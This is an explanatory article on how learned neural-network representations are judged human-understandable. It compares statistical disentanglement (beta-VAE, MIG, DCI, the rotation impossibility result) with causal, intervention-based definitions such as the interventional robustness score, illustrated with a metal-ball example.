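# Causal definitions of a human-understandable learned representation, compared with statistical disentanglement

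## Learned representations, causal models and the question of understanding

A neural network that classifies photographs turns the pixels into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and after many such steps computes its answer from the last list. These intermediate numbers are the network's learned representation. Training produces them without a programmer choosing what they stand for, and they usually come without names. People who have to rely on such a network, or repair it, want to know when one of these numbers represents something they can understand.

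Researchers define a human-understandable representation in two broad ways. Statistical definitions require the learned variables to be independent of one another, or each variable to carry information about a single property of the world. Causal definitions are based on what happens to the variables when somebody changes something in the world, such as the position of an object in front of the camera, and some also include an explicit model of the person who must understand the representation. The two kinds of definition often agree when the properties of the world vary independently, but they disagree when those properties are correlated or affect each other, as they usually do outside the laboratory.

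### From heat maps to concepts

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier's output is a saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a simple case where such a map falls short. A classifier labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive", and the map highlights the car. The highlighted object is a car, but it is also red and sporty, so the map fits at least three accounts of what the classifier detects. These accounts imply different labels for a grey sports car, a red fire engine or a beige family saloon.

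Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested a version of this complaint on people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture, and varied how often the word matched the object. They then removed the words and measured the drop in accuracy, which showed roughly whether a network relied on the object or the word. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much each mattered to the network. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

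That was a small study of two kinds of map, both now old, and newer maps may well do better. It's less clear that a sharper map would help with the sports car, since it would still only mark a place. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) make the general point that saliency methods locate the evidence without naming it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out a second ambiguity. "Why a sports car?" and "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" call for different evidence, so a map that doesn't specify which question it answers can mislead a reader who had the other one in mind.

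Researchers moved to explanations in terms of concepts, meaning named properties such as "red" or "car". An explanation such as "the output depended on variable 7, which is redness" is useful only if variable 7 behaves like what the reader calls redness. Marconato and colleagues criticize the field for having no agreed test for this. Some developers look for variables that are rarely active, some for variables that resemble training examples, and others for variables that match human labels, but nobody has shown that meeting any of these criteria amounts to being understandable.

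### The world, the input, the machine and the person

Four sets of variables are enough to state the question. The generative factors, G, are the properties of the world, such as an object's size or position, that cause the observed input. The input, X, is the image or text. The machine representation, M, is the set of internal variables the model computes from X. The human concepts, H, are the properties a particular person perceives in X and has names for.

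Marconato and colleagues keep G and H separate, modelling the machine and the person as two observers of the same input. Much research merges them by treating the true factors as if everyone understood them. But a colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some wavelengths that help to cause the image. The biological processes that make an apple look ripe are also generative factors, and most people who can pick a ripe apple could not name any of them.

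### Concepts inside the model and concepts extracted afterwards

Developers can build named concepts into a system. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network of the form f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to a short list of predicted concepts and f computes the output from that list alone. In their main example, the network grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts that radiologists also use to assign the grade, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Training requires X-rays labeled with both the concepts and the grade.

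The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on about 36,000 X-ray data points. The typical error in the grade was 0.418 when Koh and colleagues trained f and g together, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck model was slightly less accurate, misclassifying 19.9% of birds against 17.5%. With the bottleneck, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that entry, and f recomputes the grade.

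Koh and colleagues make clear that this correction changes the predicted value inside the model, not the knee itself. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong "swelling" value can then improve the predicted grade, although inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also lists a different operation as an intervention, in which the user edits the raw input so that the concept appears or disappears. A claim about the effect of changing the model, the input or the world doesn't automatically apply to the other two.

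Human labels are the main expense of this approach, and some newer variants don't need them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the list of concepts and a second model, trained to match images with text, supplies the scores. With or without human labels, the entry called "bone spur" may also carry information about something else, a fault known as concept leakage.

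The other place is after training. An after-the-fact concept extractor takes a finished network, with whatever M it has, and computes a separate set of named variables from M. Kim and colleagues built a well-known one. To look for "striped" in a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects some photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v. For each zebra picture the analyst then computes how the network's zebra score h would respond to a small step in that direction,

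S = ∇h · v,

where ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. The result is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Any set of photographs yields some vector, even a meaningless set, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and discard concepts whose results do not hold steady.

This method lets the analyst choose a concept long after training, without changing the network, but the network may never have learned that concept. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers of this general sort to their ordinary X-ray network, the typical error on the ten clinical concepts was 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

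Other extractors start without a predefined concept. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and people name the directions afterward. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the method reached language models with billions of parameters in 2024. The question of understanding is most pressing for these extractors because nothing in the procedure refers to a person until the naming starts. The results are also unstable. According to Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, the same autoencoder can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random starting point differs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that a trained sparse autoencoder is evidence of one economical way to describe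 the activations, and that a separate argument is needed to show that this description is unique.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Talk of "changing" a property needs a precise meaning, and structural causal models supply one. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, of the form

Vᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Vᵢ, Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is noise, meaning everything that affects Vᵢ and has no variable of its own in the model. The sign := matters. As *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains, the left side takes its value from the right side, so nobody may rearrange the equation to make the effect produce its cause.

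An intervention, written do(Vᵢ := v), forces the variable Vᵢ to take the value v regardless of its usual causes. In the model, it replaces the equation for Vᵢ with the constant v and leaves every other equation unchanged. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, it erases the arrows that point into Vᵢ.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* illustrates the need for this with two genes whose activity shows the same strong correlation with some trait of an organism. Gene A is a cause of the trait, so knocking it out reduces the trait. Gene B only shares a cause with the trait, so knocking it out leaves the trait unchanged. Such a shared cause, called a confounder, makes two variables correlated although neither affects the other. Measurements of the undisturbed organism look the same for both genes.

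### The metal ball

Suppose a photographer takes pictures of metal balls. Four generative factors vary: size, position, temperature and colour. The photographer worked in two sessions. In the morning the balls were mostly large and mostly on the left of the frame, and in the afternoon mostly small and on the right, for no better reason than where the table stood. Temperature, on the other hand, really does affect colour, because hot metal glows. The structural causal model is:

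- session := a fair coin
- size := f₁(session, N₁)
- position := f₂(session, N₂)
- temperature := N₃
- colour := f₄(temperature, N₄)
- X := f₅(size, position, temperature, colour, N₅)

Temperature appears separately in the last line because the air shimmers above a hot ball, so a picture can show heat apart from colour.

Now some numbers. In the morning 90% of the balls are large and 90% are on the left; in the afternoon both figures are 10%. Within a session, size and position are unrelated. How likely is a ball to be on the left, given that it is large? A large ball is probably a morning ball, with probability 0.9, so

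p(left | large) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Forcing the ball to be large is another matter. If an assistant swaps in a large ball whatever the session, its size is no longer a clue to the time of day, and the two sessions keep their original weight of one half each:

p(left | do(large)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

For the other pair, half the balls are hot, and 82% of hot balls and 18% of cold ones look red (some cold balls are painted red). A table of temperature against colour then has exactly the same proportions as one of size against position, but the interventions distinguish the two pairs.

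| Question | When observing | When forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Is a large ball on the left? | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Is a hot ball red? | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Is a red ball hot? | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Heating a ball makes it more likely to be red, but painting it red does not change its temperature. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023) gives a similar example, in which moving up a mountain changes the temperature but heating the mountain does not change its height.

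A researcher who inspects a learned representation can make the same mistake. Suppose one variable in M records only the size of the ball. A researcher who guesses "left" whenever the variable indicates a large ball will be right in 82% of the photographs, and may conclude that the variable encodes position. If somebody then places the balls at random, the success rate falls to 50%. Joshi and colleagues see this problem across interpretability research, where researchers often use evidence of association to support claims about what would happen under a change.

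Six answers to the question of when a person can understand M are in circulation. In terms of the ball, they require the following:

- The variables in M are statistically independent of one another in the photographs, or each is informative about only one of the four factors.
- The variable for size stays the same as long as the size does, even when somebody forcibly changes the position, temperature and colour.
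- The photographs, together with stated assumptions, determine the true factors up to a harmless ambiguity such as their order and their units.
- Each variable that is meant to be understandable follows one concept of a particular person, through a relation simple enough for that person to follow.
- Heating the ball in the person's causal model and translating the result into the machine's variables gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening in the machine's causal model.
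- A user can predict from a picture which concepts will be active in the model, and from those concepts what the model will output, which is the criterion that *Interpreto* (2025), a description of a software library for explaining language models, adopts.

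## Disentanglement as statistical independence

Statistical disentanglement, the first of these answers, is probably the oldest, and it requires the least. It uses only observed data, so nobody has to label the photographs, draw a causal diagram or describe the person who will read the result.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, assumed that several separate factors generate the data, and that most of what a model learns about one factor holds across many settings of the others. A network that has learned to recognise a large ball on the left should then recognise one on the right. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) described separating the factors as almost the same as solving in advance every task the data could serve, since a later learner would only have to pick out the few factors it needed. Disentanglement differs from invariance, in which a network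 learns to ignore a factor such as position and no longer represents it.

Independence turned this aim into something a computer could optimise. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, imagine a simulator that draws an object's shape, colour and size independently, so that it produces small green apples, small red ones and big green ones. A classifier that relies only on a variable for shape works equally well on all of them. Most earlier methods required knowing the number or nature of the factors beforehand, which is often impossible with unfamiliar data. Labels also limit what a network can find. On pictures of chairs, a rival method trained with labels separated out the labelled viewing angle, while the β-VAE found the angle without labels, and also the width of the chair and the style of its legs. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to discover the concepts in a data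 set, and definitions that need a causal model or a person's vocabulary lose some of it.

### The objective, term by term

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks. The encoder turns each input X into a distribution q(M | X), usually a mean and a spread for each variable, and the decoder tries to rebuild X from a sample of M. The β-VAE maximises this quantity, averaged over the data:

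E[log p(X | M)] − β · KL(q(M | X) ‖ p(M)).

The first term increases as the decoder rebuilds the input more accurately. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The prior p(M) is a set of independent standard Gaussians. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. A β above 1 leaves the encoder less capacity for describing each image and pulls its variables towards independence, but also makes reconstructions blurrier. A variant from *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) loosens the capacity limit during training so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time.

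It was not clear at first why this penalty should separate factors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the average divergence is a sum of three parts:

I(X; M) + KL(q(M) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(Mⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(Mⱼ) ‖ p(Mⱼ)),

where q(M) is the distribution of M over the whole data set. The mutual information I(X; M) is the amount that M reveals about which input produced it. The middle part is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the variables are independent. The last part keeps each variable close to its own prior.

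The β-VAE multiplies all of this by β, so a large β also makes the encoder discard information about the image. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied only the total correlation by β in their β-TCVAE. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE, from the same year, penalises the same quantity but needs an additional network to estimate it. On two-dimensional shapes and synthetic faces, the β-TCVAE separated the factors better than the β-VAE did, and lower total correlation went with better separation. About half of its runs could still turn out poorly.

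### Two scores and what they reward

Chen and colleagues measured separation with a score of their own, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each of K known factors, an analyst finds the variable that carries the most information about that factor, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy H (its total uncertainty):

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(M₍₁₎; Gₖ) − I(M₍₂₎; Gₖ)] / H(Gₖ),

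where M₍₁₎ and M₍₂₎ are the best and second-best variables for Gₖ. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a representation that stores each factor in a single variable.

Eastwood and Williams proposed the other common score in 2018. Its name, DCI, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and researchers usually report the first. The analyst trains a predictor for each factor and records Rᵢⱼ, the importance of variable j for predicting factor i. Dividing by the variable's total importance gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the score is

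D = Σⱼ ρⱼ (1 − H(P·ⱼ)).

Here H(P·ⱼ) is the entropy of variable j's shares, scaled so that equal shares give 1, and ρⱼ is that variable's fraction of the total importance. The score is higher when each variable helps predict only one factor. Completeness is the same calculation for each factor across the variables, and informativeness is how well the predictors predict the factors.

Suppose size and position are independent and take two values each. If one variable has four values, one for each combination, and the other variables are empty, the MIG is 1 because each factor sits in a single variable, but DCI disentanglement is 0. If two variables are instead identical copies of size and a third holds position, DCI disentanglement is 1, but the MIG falls to 0.5 because the two copies are equally informative about size. The two scores can also disagree on learned representations. Locatello,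 Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, show two models that look similarly well separated. One has a MIG of 0.66 and DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94.

Training under the statistical view requires no labels, but calculating either score requires the true factor values for the test images.

### The 45-degree rotation

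Higgins and colleagues warned in 2017 that independent variables are not necessarily disentangled, since older techniques such as principal component analysis also project data onto independent axes that need not match any factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues formalized this warning as an impossibility theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018).

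Its simplest case needs two factors. Let size G₁ and position G₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

G₁′ = (G₁ + G₂)/√2,  G₂′ = (G₂ − G₁)/√2.

The new coordinates each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (E[G₂²] − E[G₁²])/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. So the new pair has the same distribution as the old one.

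Putting the reverse rotation before the process that makes images from size and position gives a combined process that takes G₁′ and G₂′ as inputs and produces the same images with the same probabilities. A change in size alone shifts both G₁′ and G₂′. A learner trained only on images cannot determine which pair produced them. Variables that match either pair have zero total correlation but mix the two factors in the other pair, so variables that match G₁′ and G₂′ mix size with position.

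The general proof works for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. It stretches each factor separately into a standard Gaussian, multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, and then undoes the stretching. Infinitely many such matrices work. The stretching matters because rotation alone would change some distributions, such as one spread evenly over a square.

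Locatello and colleagues point out that similar results were already known in causal inference and in nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of how to unmix signals. The theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, so it does not rule out that a particular network trained on particular images might favour the right axes. Machine-learning researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. Experiments were needed to determine how far the existing methods had useful biases.

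### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods, including the β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, on seven data sets of simple images, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random starting points per strength. Every model had the same architecture and ten variables. They computed six disentanglement scores, including the MIG and DCI disentanglement.

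The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, so a run with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

Users also have no clear way to recognise the lucky runs, because reconstruction error, total correlation and the other quantities available without labels showed no clear relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the settings with labels and then reusing them. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random pick in 80.7% of trials on the same data set with the same score. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score was different too. A method with no value would get about 50%.

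The study also found that most of the methods did not produce independence in the variables that people use in practice. The penalties generally lowered the total correlation among values sampled from the encoder. But people use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the total correlation among the means generally rose as the penalty got stronger. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

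Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples either, although researchers in 2013 had hoped they would. This result is weaker evidence because many of the models were not well disentangled. The experiment didn't test whether people understood the variables.

### Ways to choose among the solutions

Researchers usually respond to the theorem by adding a little information. Locatello and colleagues themselves recommended looking at grouped images, sequences in time and learners that interact with their surroundings. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also includes labels, paired observations and restrictions on the decoder in its list of constraints.

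The rotation example shows how each could help. Given a few photographs labelled with size, a user can check whether one variable tracks the labels or two do. A pair of photographs of the same ball in two places can also help, without any labels. Only one variable differs between the pictures with the original axes, while both differ with the rotated axes, so a training penalty on the number of variables that change would reject the rotation. A restriction on the decoder could help when each picture shows two balls. If the decoder has to draw each picture as a sum of two parts, each from its own block of variables, then variables that mix the two balls would generally fail to reproduce the pictures.

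These replies are good, but each loses some of what made the statistical view attractive. Someone has to supply the labels, or know that the scene splits into two parts. The paired photographs are the most awkward case for a purely statistical definition, because the easiest way to get them is to intervene by moving the ball while holding its size fixed. The identifiability theorems cover exactly what each kind of additional information guarantees.

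### Training on correlated factors

So far the true factors have been independent, but in the metal-ball photographs size and position are correlated: 82% of large balls are on the left and 82% of small ones are on the right. A perfect representation, with one variable for size and another for position, has a total correlation of 0.32 bits, so the penalty counts against it.

The penalty is lower for a representation that keeps the variable for size but replaces position with a variable that is 1 for "large and left" or "small and right" and 0 otherwise. This second variable is 1 for 82% of the large balls and 82% of the small ones, so it is independent of size, and the total correlation is zero. Together, the two variables still determine the ball's position. But the second one flips both when somebody moves the ball and when somebody swaps it for one of another size, which a disentangled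 variable should not do. The MIG is only slightly lower for this mixed representation (0.66) than for the perfect one (0.68).

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of uneven and correlated sampling by training models on synthetic faces in which only the two pose angles varied. They sampled the angles in four ways, ranging from uniform and independent to correlated, with the most common pose at most four times as likely as the rarest. (For the balls, the corresponding ratio is about 4.6.) Under every kind of sampling, some runs separated the two angles, but such runs were less likely overall when the sampling was uneven. The β-TCVAE still did better than the β-VAE. The experiment shows that these methods can sometimes separate two mildly correlated factors, but not that they would separate many strongly correlated ones.

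More telling, I think many readers would agree, is the standard of success.

Chen and colleagues define disentangling correlated factors as finding variables that can "independently act and perturb the generated result", no matter how biased the sampling is. Total correlation does not measure whether variables can be changed independently in this way. Marconato and colleagues likewise allow disentangled factors to be correlated through a confounder.

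### Symmetry in place of independence

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, avoided the difficulty by leaving probability out of the definition. They start from transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the others alone, such as moving an object sideways. A set of transformations that people can combine and undo forms a group, T. Suppose T splits into independent subgroups T₁ × … × Tₙ, for example one for position and one for colour. Let f be the map that leads from a state of the world w, through the image, to M. Then M is disentangled with respect to that split if:

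- each transformation t of the world has a corresponding transformation of M;
- f(t · w) = t · f(w), so transforming the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming M;
- M splits into parts M₁, …, Mₙ such that each Tᵢ changes only Mᵢ.

Their worked example is an object on a grid that wraps round at the edges, with a colour that moves in steps round a circle of hues. If there are N positions in each direction and N hues, one suitable representation is

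f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

A step to the right multiplies the first entry by e^(2πi/N) and leaves the other two unchanged. Each entry is a complex number, so storing it takes two real variables. The definition allows this, but the MIG would penalise the representation for spreading one factor over two variables.

The definition also implies that some properties cannot be separated. Rotating an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from making the same rotations in reverse order. Three-dimensional rotations therefore do not split into three independent subgroups, so no representation can disentangle them axis by axis, and orientation has to remain a single part.

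For the metal ball, the correlation between size and position no longer matters, because moving the ball does not change its size. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the definition with the same two properties. Temperature and colour fit the definition less well, because heating the ball changes both.

The definition's main weakness is that somebody has to supply the split. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may split in ways that mix position with colour, and they leave the search for a natural split to future work. They suggest that a learner could find it by acting on the world. A follow-up makes the stronger claim in its title, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019). *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments*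 (2020) reported that nobody had yet proposed a practical method for learning such representations. The definition contains no structural causal model, but using it seems to require much the same access to the world as a causal definition.

### The criterion in 2026

Most of this work dates from 2012 to 2020. By 2026, the independence penalty seems to be treated more as one part of training than as a definition of what makes a variable meaningful. Li and colleagues describe every representation-learning method by a task, which determines what information M must keep, and a constraint on the structure of M. They class the VAE's divergence term as a generic, non-causal constraint, alongside compression, sparsity and discrete codes. One taxonomy is weak evidence of what a whole field thinks, but it fits current practice with language models, where sparse autoencoders are trained to have few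 active variables rather than independent ones.

Some causal methods also keep the divergence term, in a modified form. Li and colleagues list a family of methods that replace the fixed prior p(M) with p(M | U), where U is something recorded with each input, such as a label, a time or a collection site. The variables then only have to be independent given U. For example, a photographer who had recorded the session for each picture of a metal ball could use the session as U. The divergence term would then no longer penalize the true size and position, because they are correlated only across sessions.

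## Disentanglement tested by interventions on the world

Training the variables to be independent within each session works only if the photographer recorded which session each photo came from. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) avoids this requirement by defining disentanglement in terms of causes instead of probabilities. Under this definition, two properties of the world are separate if changing one does not change the other, even if they are correlated. A learned variable is disentangled if it responds to only one of them.

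This definition refers only to the factors G, the input X and the representation M, not to a person, so a variable can satisfy it by tracking something that nobody has a name for. The motive is robustness. A robot needs an object's shape and position to grasp it, so the variables it uses for grasping shouldn't change when only the object's colour changes.

### Separate factors and separate variables

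Suter and colleagues start with the world. They call a causal process disentangled if it has this form:

- C := N_C
- Gᵢ := fᵢ(C, Nᵢ), for each factor i
- X := g(G₁, …, G_K, N_X)

C stands for any confounders, and the noise terms are independent. No factor appears in another factor's equation, so p(Gᵢ | do(Gⱼ := g)) = p(Gᵢ), even where p(Gᵢ | Gⱼ = g) differs from p(Gᵢ). One of their examples is a set of objects made by 3D printers that can print certain shapes only in some colours. Shape and colour are then correlated, but repainting an object does not change its shape. The size and position of the metal balls also fit this form, but their temperature and colour do not.

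Whether M is disentangled is a separate matter, since a network can blend two factors that are perfectly separate in the world. Marconato and colleagues state the requirement as follows. For every variable Mⱼ there must be a factor Gᵢ such that, while somebody holds Gᵢ fixed, Mⱼ stays unchanged however the other factors are forcibly changed. (They prove that this is equivalent to the first condition of concept alignment.)

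### From one disagreement to a score

Suter and colleagues turn the requirement into a number in three steps. Take a variable Mⱼ that may represent the factor Gᵢ, and write G₋ᵢ for all the other factors. The post-interventional disagreement is

PIDA = d( E[Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ := g)], E[Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ := g, G₋ᵢ := g′)] ),

where d is a distance. For the metal balls, a researcher forces the size to "large", lets everything else vary as usual and records the average of Mⱼ. The researcher then also forces the position, temperature and colour to particular values and measures how far the average moves.

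For each value g, the second step takes the largest disagreement over all settings g′ of the other factors. It then averages these maxima, weighting each value g by how often it occurs, to give the expected worst case, EMPIDA. If a variable is steady for nine colours and jumps for the tenth, only the jump determines the maximum.

The last step puts the result on a common scale. The interventional robustness score is

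IRS = 1 − EMPIDA / EMPIDA₀,

where EMPIDA₀ is the largest shift from the variable's overall average that any setting of the factors can produce. A score of 1 means that the other factors have no effect while Gᵢ is fixed. Each variable receives its highest score over all the factors, and the factor that gives this maximum is the one it mainly represents. The definition also covers groups of variables, so a network may store an angle as a sine and a cosine.

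Marconato and colleagues let d compare whole distributions instead of averages, so it can also detect a change in a variable's spread when its average stays the same. They count a representation as disentangled only if the expected worst case is exactly zero for every variable.

### Two codes for two bits

A small example shows how far this test can differ from a test of independence. Let size S and position P be bits, where S = 1 means "large" and P = 1 means "left". Both bits are 1 in 40% of the photographs, both are 0 in another 40%, and each of the two mismatched combinations occurs in 10%. A confounder produces the correlation. One code stores (S, P), and another stores (S, S XOR P), where S XOR P is 1 when the bits differ. A reader can recover both bits from either code.

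The variables in the first code share 1 + 1 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits of information, while those in the second are independent, because S XOR P is 1 for 20% of the small balls and 20% of the large ones. As with the metal balls, a penalty on dependence therefore favours the second code, which mixes the factors.

Suppose an assistant forces the ball to be small. The ball is still equally likely to be on the left or right, so S XOR P averages 0.5. Moving the ball left changes S XOR P to 1, and moving it right changes it to 0, a shift of 0.5 either way. Holding the position fixed and changing the size also shifts S XOR P by 0.5.

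| Variable | Worst shift, size fixed | Worst shift, position fixed | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| S XOR P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The code (S, P) passes and the code (S, S XOR P) fails. The score of 0.375 for S XOR P is a little misleading. S XOR P averages 0.2 over the photographs, so its largest possible shift is 0.8 and its score is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. If size and position were uncorrelated in the photographs, the average would be 0.5 and the score would be 0. Because an intermediate score depends partly on the data set, it is safer to check whether the worst shift is zero.

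### What the test requires

Somebody must know the factors and be able to set them. With a simulator this is easy. With a fixed collection of labelled photographs, Suter and colleagues calculate the effect of an intervention by reweighting. Because no factor causes another, and the confounders affect the image only through the factors,

p(X | do(Gⱼ := g)) = Σ p(X | Gⱼ = g, G₋ⱼ) p(G₋ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the values of the other factors. In the two-bit example, a large ball on the right is a rare sight, so its photograph counts four times as much as one of a large ball on the left. The two positions then carry equal weight, as they would if somebody had placed the large balls at random. If the collection contains no large ball on the right, no weighting can help. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of factors, and Suter and colleagues report that estimation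 usually works when each group contains one to three factors.

The list of factors must also be complete. If the morning light tinted the photographs, the session would affect the image directly, and the reweighting would wrongly attribute part of the tint to the size of the ball. Physically swapping the balls would avoid that error, but a variable that mixed size with lighting would still pass the test if nobody varied the lights.

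The assumption that factors don't cause each other is probably the most restrictive. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures of a pendulum whose angle, together with the position of a lamp, determines the length and position of its shadow. The paper leaves the robustness score out of this test because moving the pendulum has to change any correct representation of the shadow, so the score would penalize the network for learning the physics. This objection applies only partly to the strict definition, because if someone could hold the shadow's length fixed, a good variable for that length would not change when the pendulum moved. But an ordinary photograph cannot show such a combination, and the objection holds when the shadow is free to follow the pendulum.

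Finally, the test measures only isolation, so a variable can meet the formal requirement without representing anything. For example, a variable that always equals 7 never shifts, so its expected worst-case shift is zero.

### Results on trained networks

Suter and colleagues applied the score to five kinds of autoencoder, each with ten variables, trained on pictures of simple shapes. The β-TCVAE scored highest, at 0.72, and the ordinary VAE lowest, at 0.33, but the β-TCVAE had the lowest DCI disentanglement score of the five.

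One variable in a DIP-VAE shows how such disagreements arise. It ranked in the top 18% of all variables on the DCI measure and in the top third on a measure based on mutual information, but in the bottom 4% on robustness. Its average value varied almost linearly with the shape's size, but moving or turning the shape could shift it considerably. Measures that examine one factor at a time missed much of this because several small effects added up. Suter and colleagues recommend using both types of measure.

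It is unclear how closely the two types of score agree. Suter and colleagues found a clear positive relation between robustness and mutual information when they compared individual variables. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) reports that most disentanglement scores had weak or negative rank correlations with the robustness score, including when the factors were independent. If that holds widely, a good statistical score is weak evidence about the effects of interventions. Some researchers now report both types. For example, *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by their average position on four scores, one of which is the robustness score.

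### Changing the picture through the representation

Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, object that the robustness score examines only the encoder. They found that a network could score well after very little training, while its reconstructions were still poor. It could also store two highly correlated factors in a single variable. So they added two measures.

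Unconfoundedness checks whether different factors use different variables. Let Aᵢ be the set of variables that the robustness score assigns to factor i. Then

UC = 1 − average of |Aᵢ ∩ Aₖ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aₖ|,

where the average runs over all pairs of factors and over the images. It is 1 when no two factors share a variable and 0 when all of them use the same ones.

Counterfactual generativeness tests the decoder. A counterfactual question asks how one observed case would have differed under a change, such as how this photograph would have looked with a smaller ball. Stumpf and Quinzan (2026), in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, note that observational data do not always determine the answer. Reddy and colleagues generate an answer from the network itself. They change the variables in Aᵢ, decode a new picture and use a separate classifier to measure how far the factor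 has changed. They then do the same with all the variables outside Aᵢ. The score is the difference between the two effects, averaged over the factors. It is 1 if each factor's own variables control it completely and the others have no influence.

They also built CANDLE, a data set of 12,546 rendered images with six factors and realistic confounding. For example, large objects never appear in some indoor scenes because they would not fit. With five variables assigned to each factor, FactorVAE had the highest robustness score, 0.88, but scored only 0.13 for unconfoundedness and 0.26 for counterfactual generativeness. Giving the network some labels and bounding boxes for the objects raised unconfoundedness to 0.27 but lowered robustness to 0.61. The networks tended to reproduce the backgrounds and lose the small objects in front of them, so a network could score high on robustness while representing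 little about the object.

Ong and colleagues found a similar gap on CANDLE in 2025. Their autoencoder, which models each variable as a function of its causes plus independent noise, had the best robustness score of the methods they compared (0.80), but its counterfactual generativeness was 0.06, about the same as a β-VAE's. Even an ideal network could not score 1 on unconfoundedness in their setup, because assigning five of its twelve variables to each of the six factors makes overlap unavoidable.

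### A consequence visible without interventions

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2021) ask how much of the causal definition a researcher can check without labels for the factors or access to the world. For tasks with labelled outcomes, they judge features by counterfactuals. A feature is a sufficient cause of the label "dog" if adding it to a picture without a dog would have produced the label. A dog's face meets this condition, but grass does not, even if it often appears behind dogs. A feature is a necessary cause if removing it from a picture of a dog would have removed the label.

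For data without labels they adopt the definition of Suter and colleagues and apply it to the features that the representation encodes:

p(Mⱼ | do(M₋ⱼ := m)) = p(Mⱼ).

An unobserved confounder generally makes the left side impossible to calculate from observed data, so Wang and Jordan derive a consequence of disentanglement that can be checked in the data. They assume positivity, which means the confounder may make some values of a feature rare but never impossible. Disentangled features must then have independent support, meaning that the values one feature can take do not depend on the values of the others. This follows because only a causal link or a common cause could make one feature restrict another's range. Disentanglement excludes the link, and positivity prevents the common cause from having this effect.

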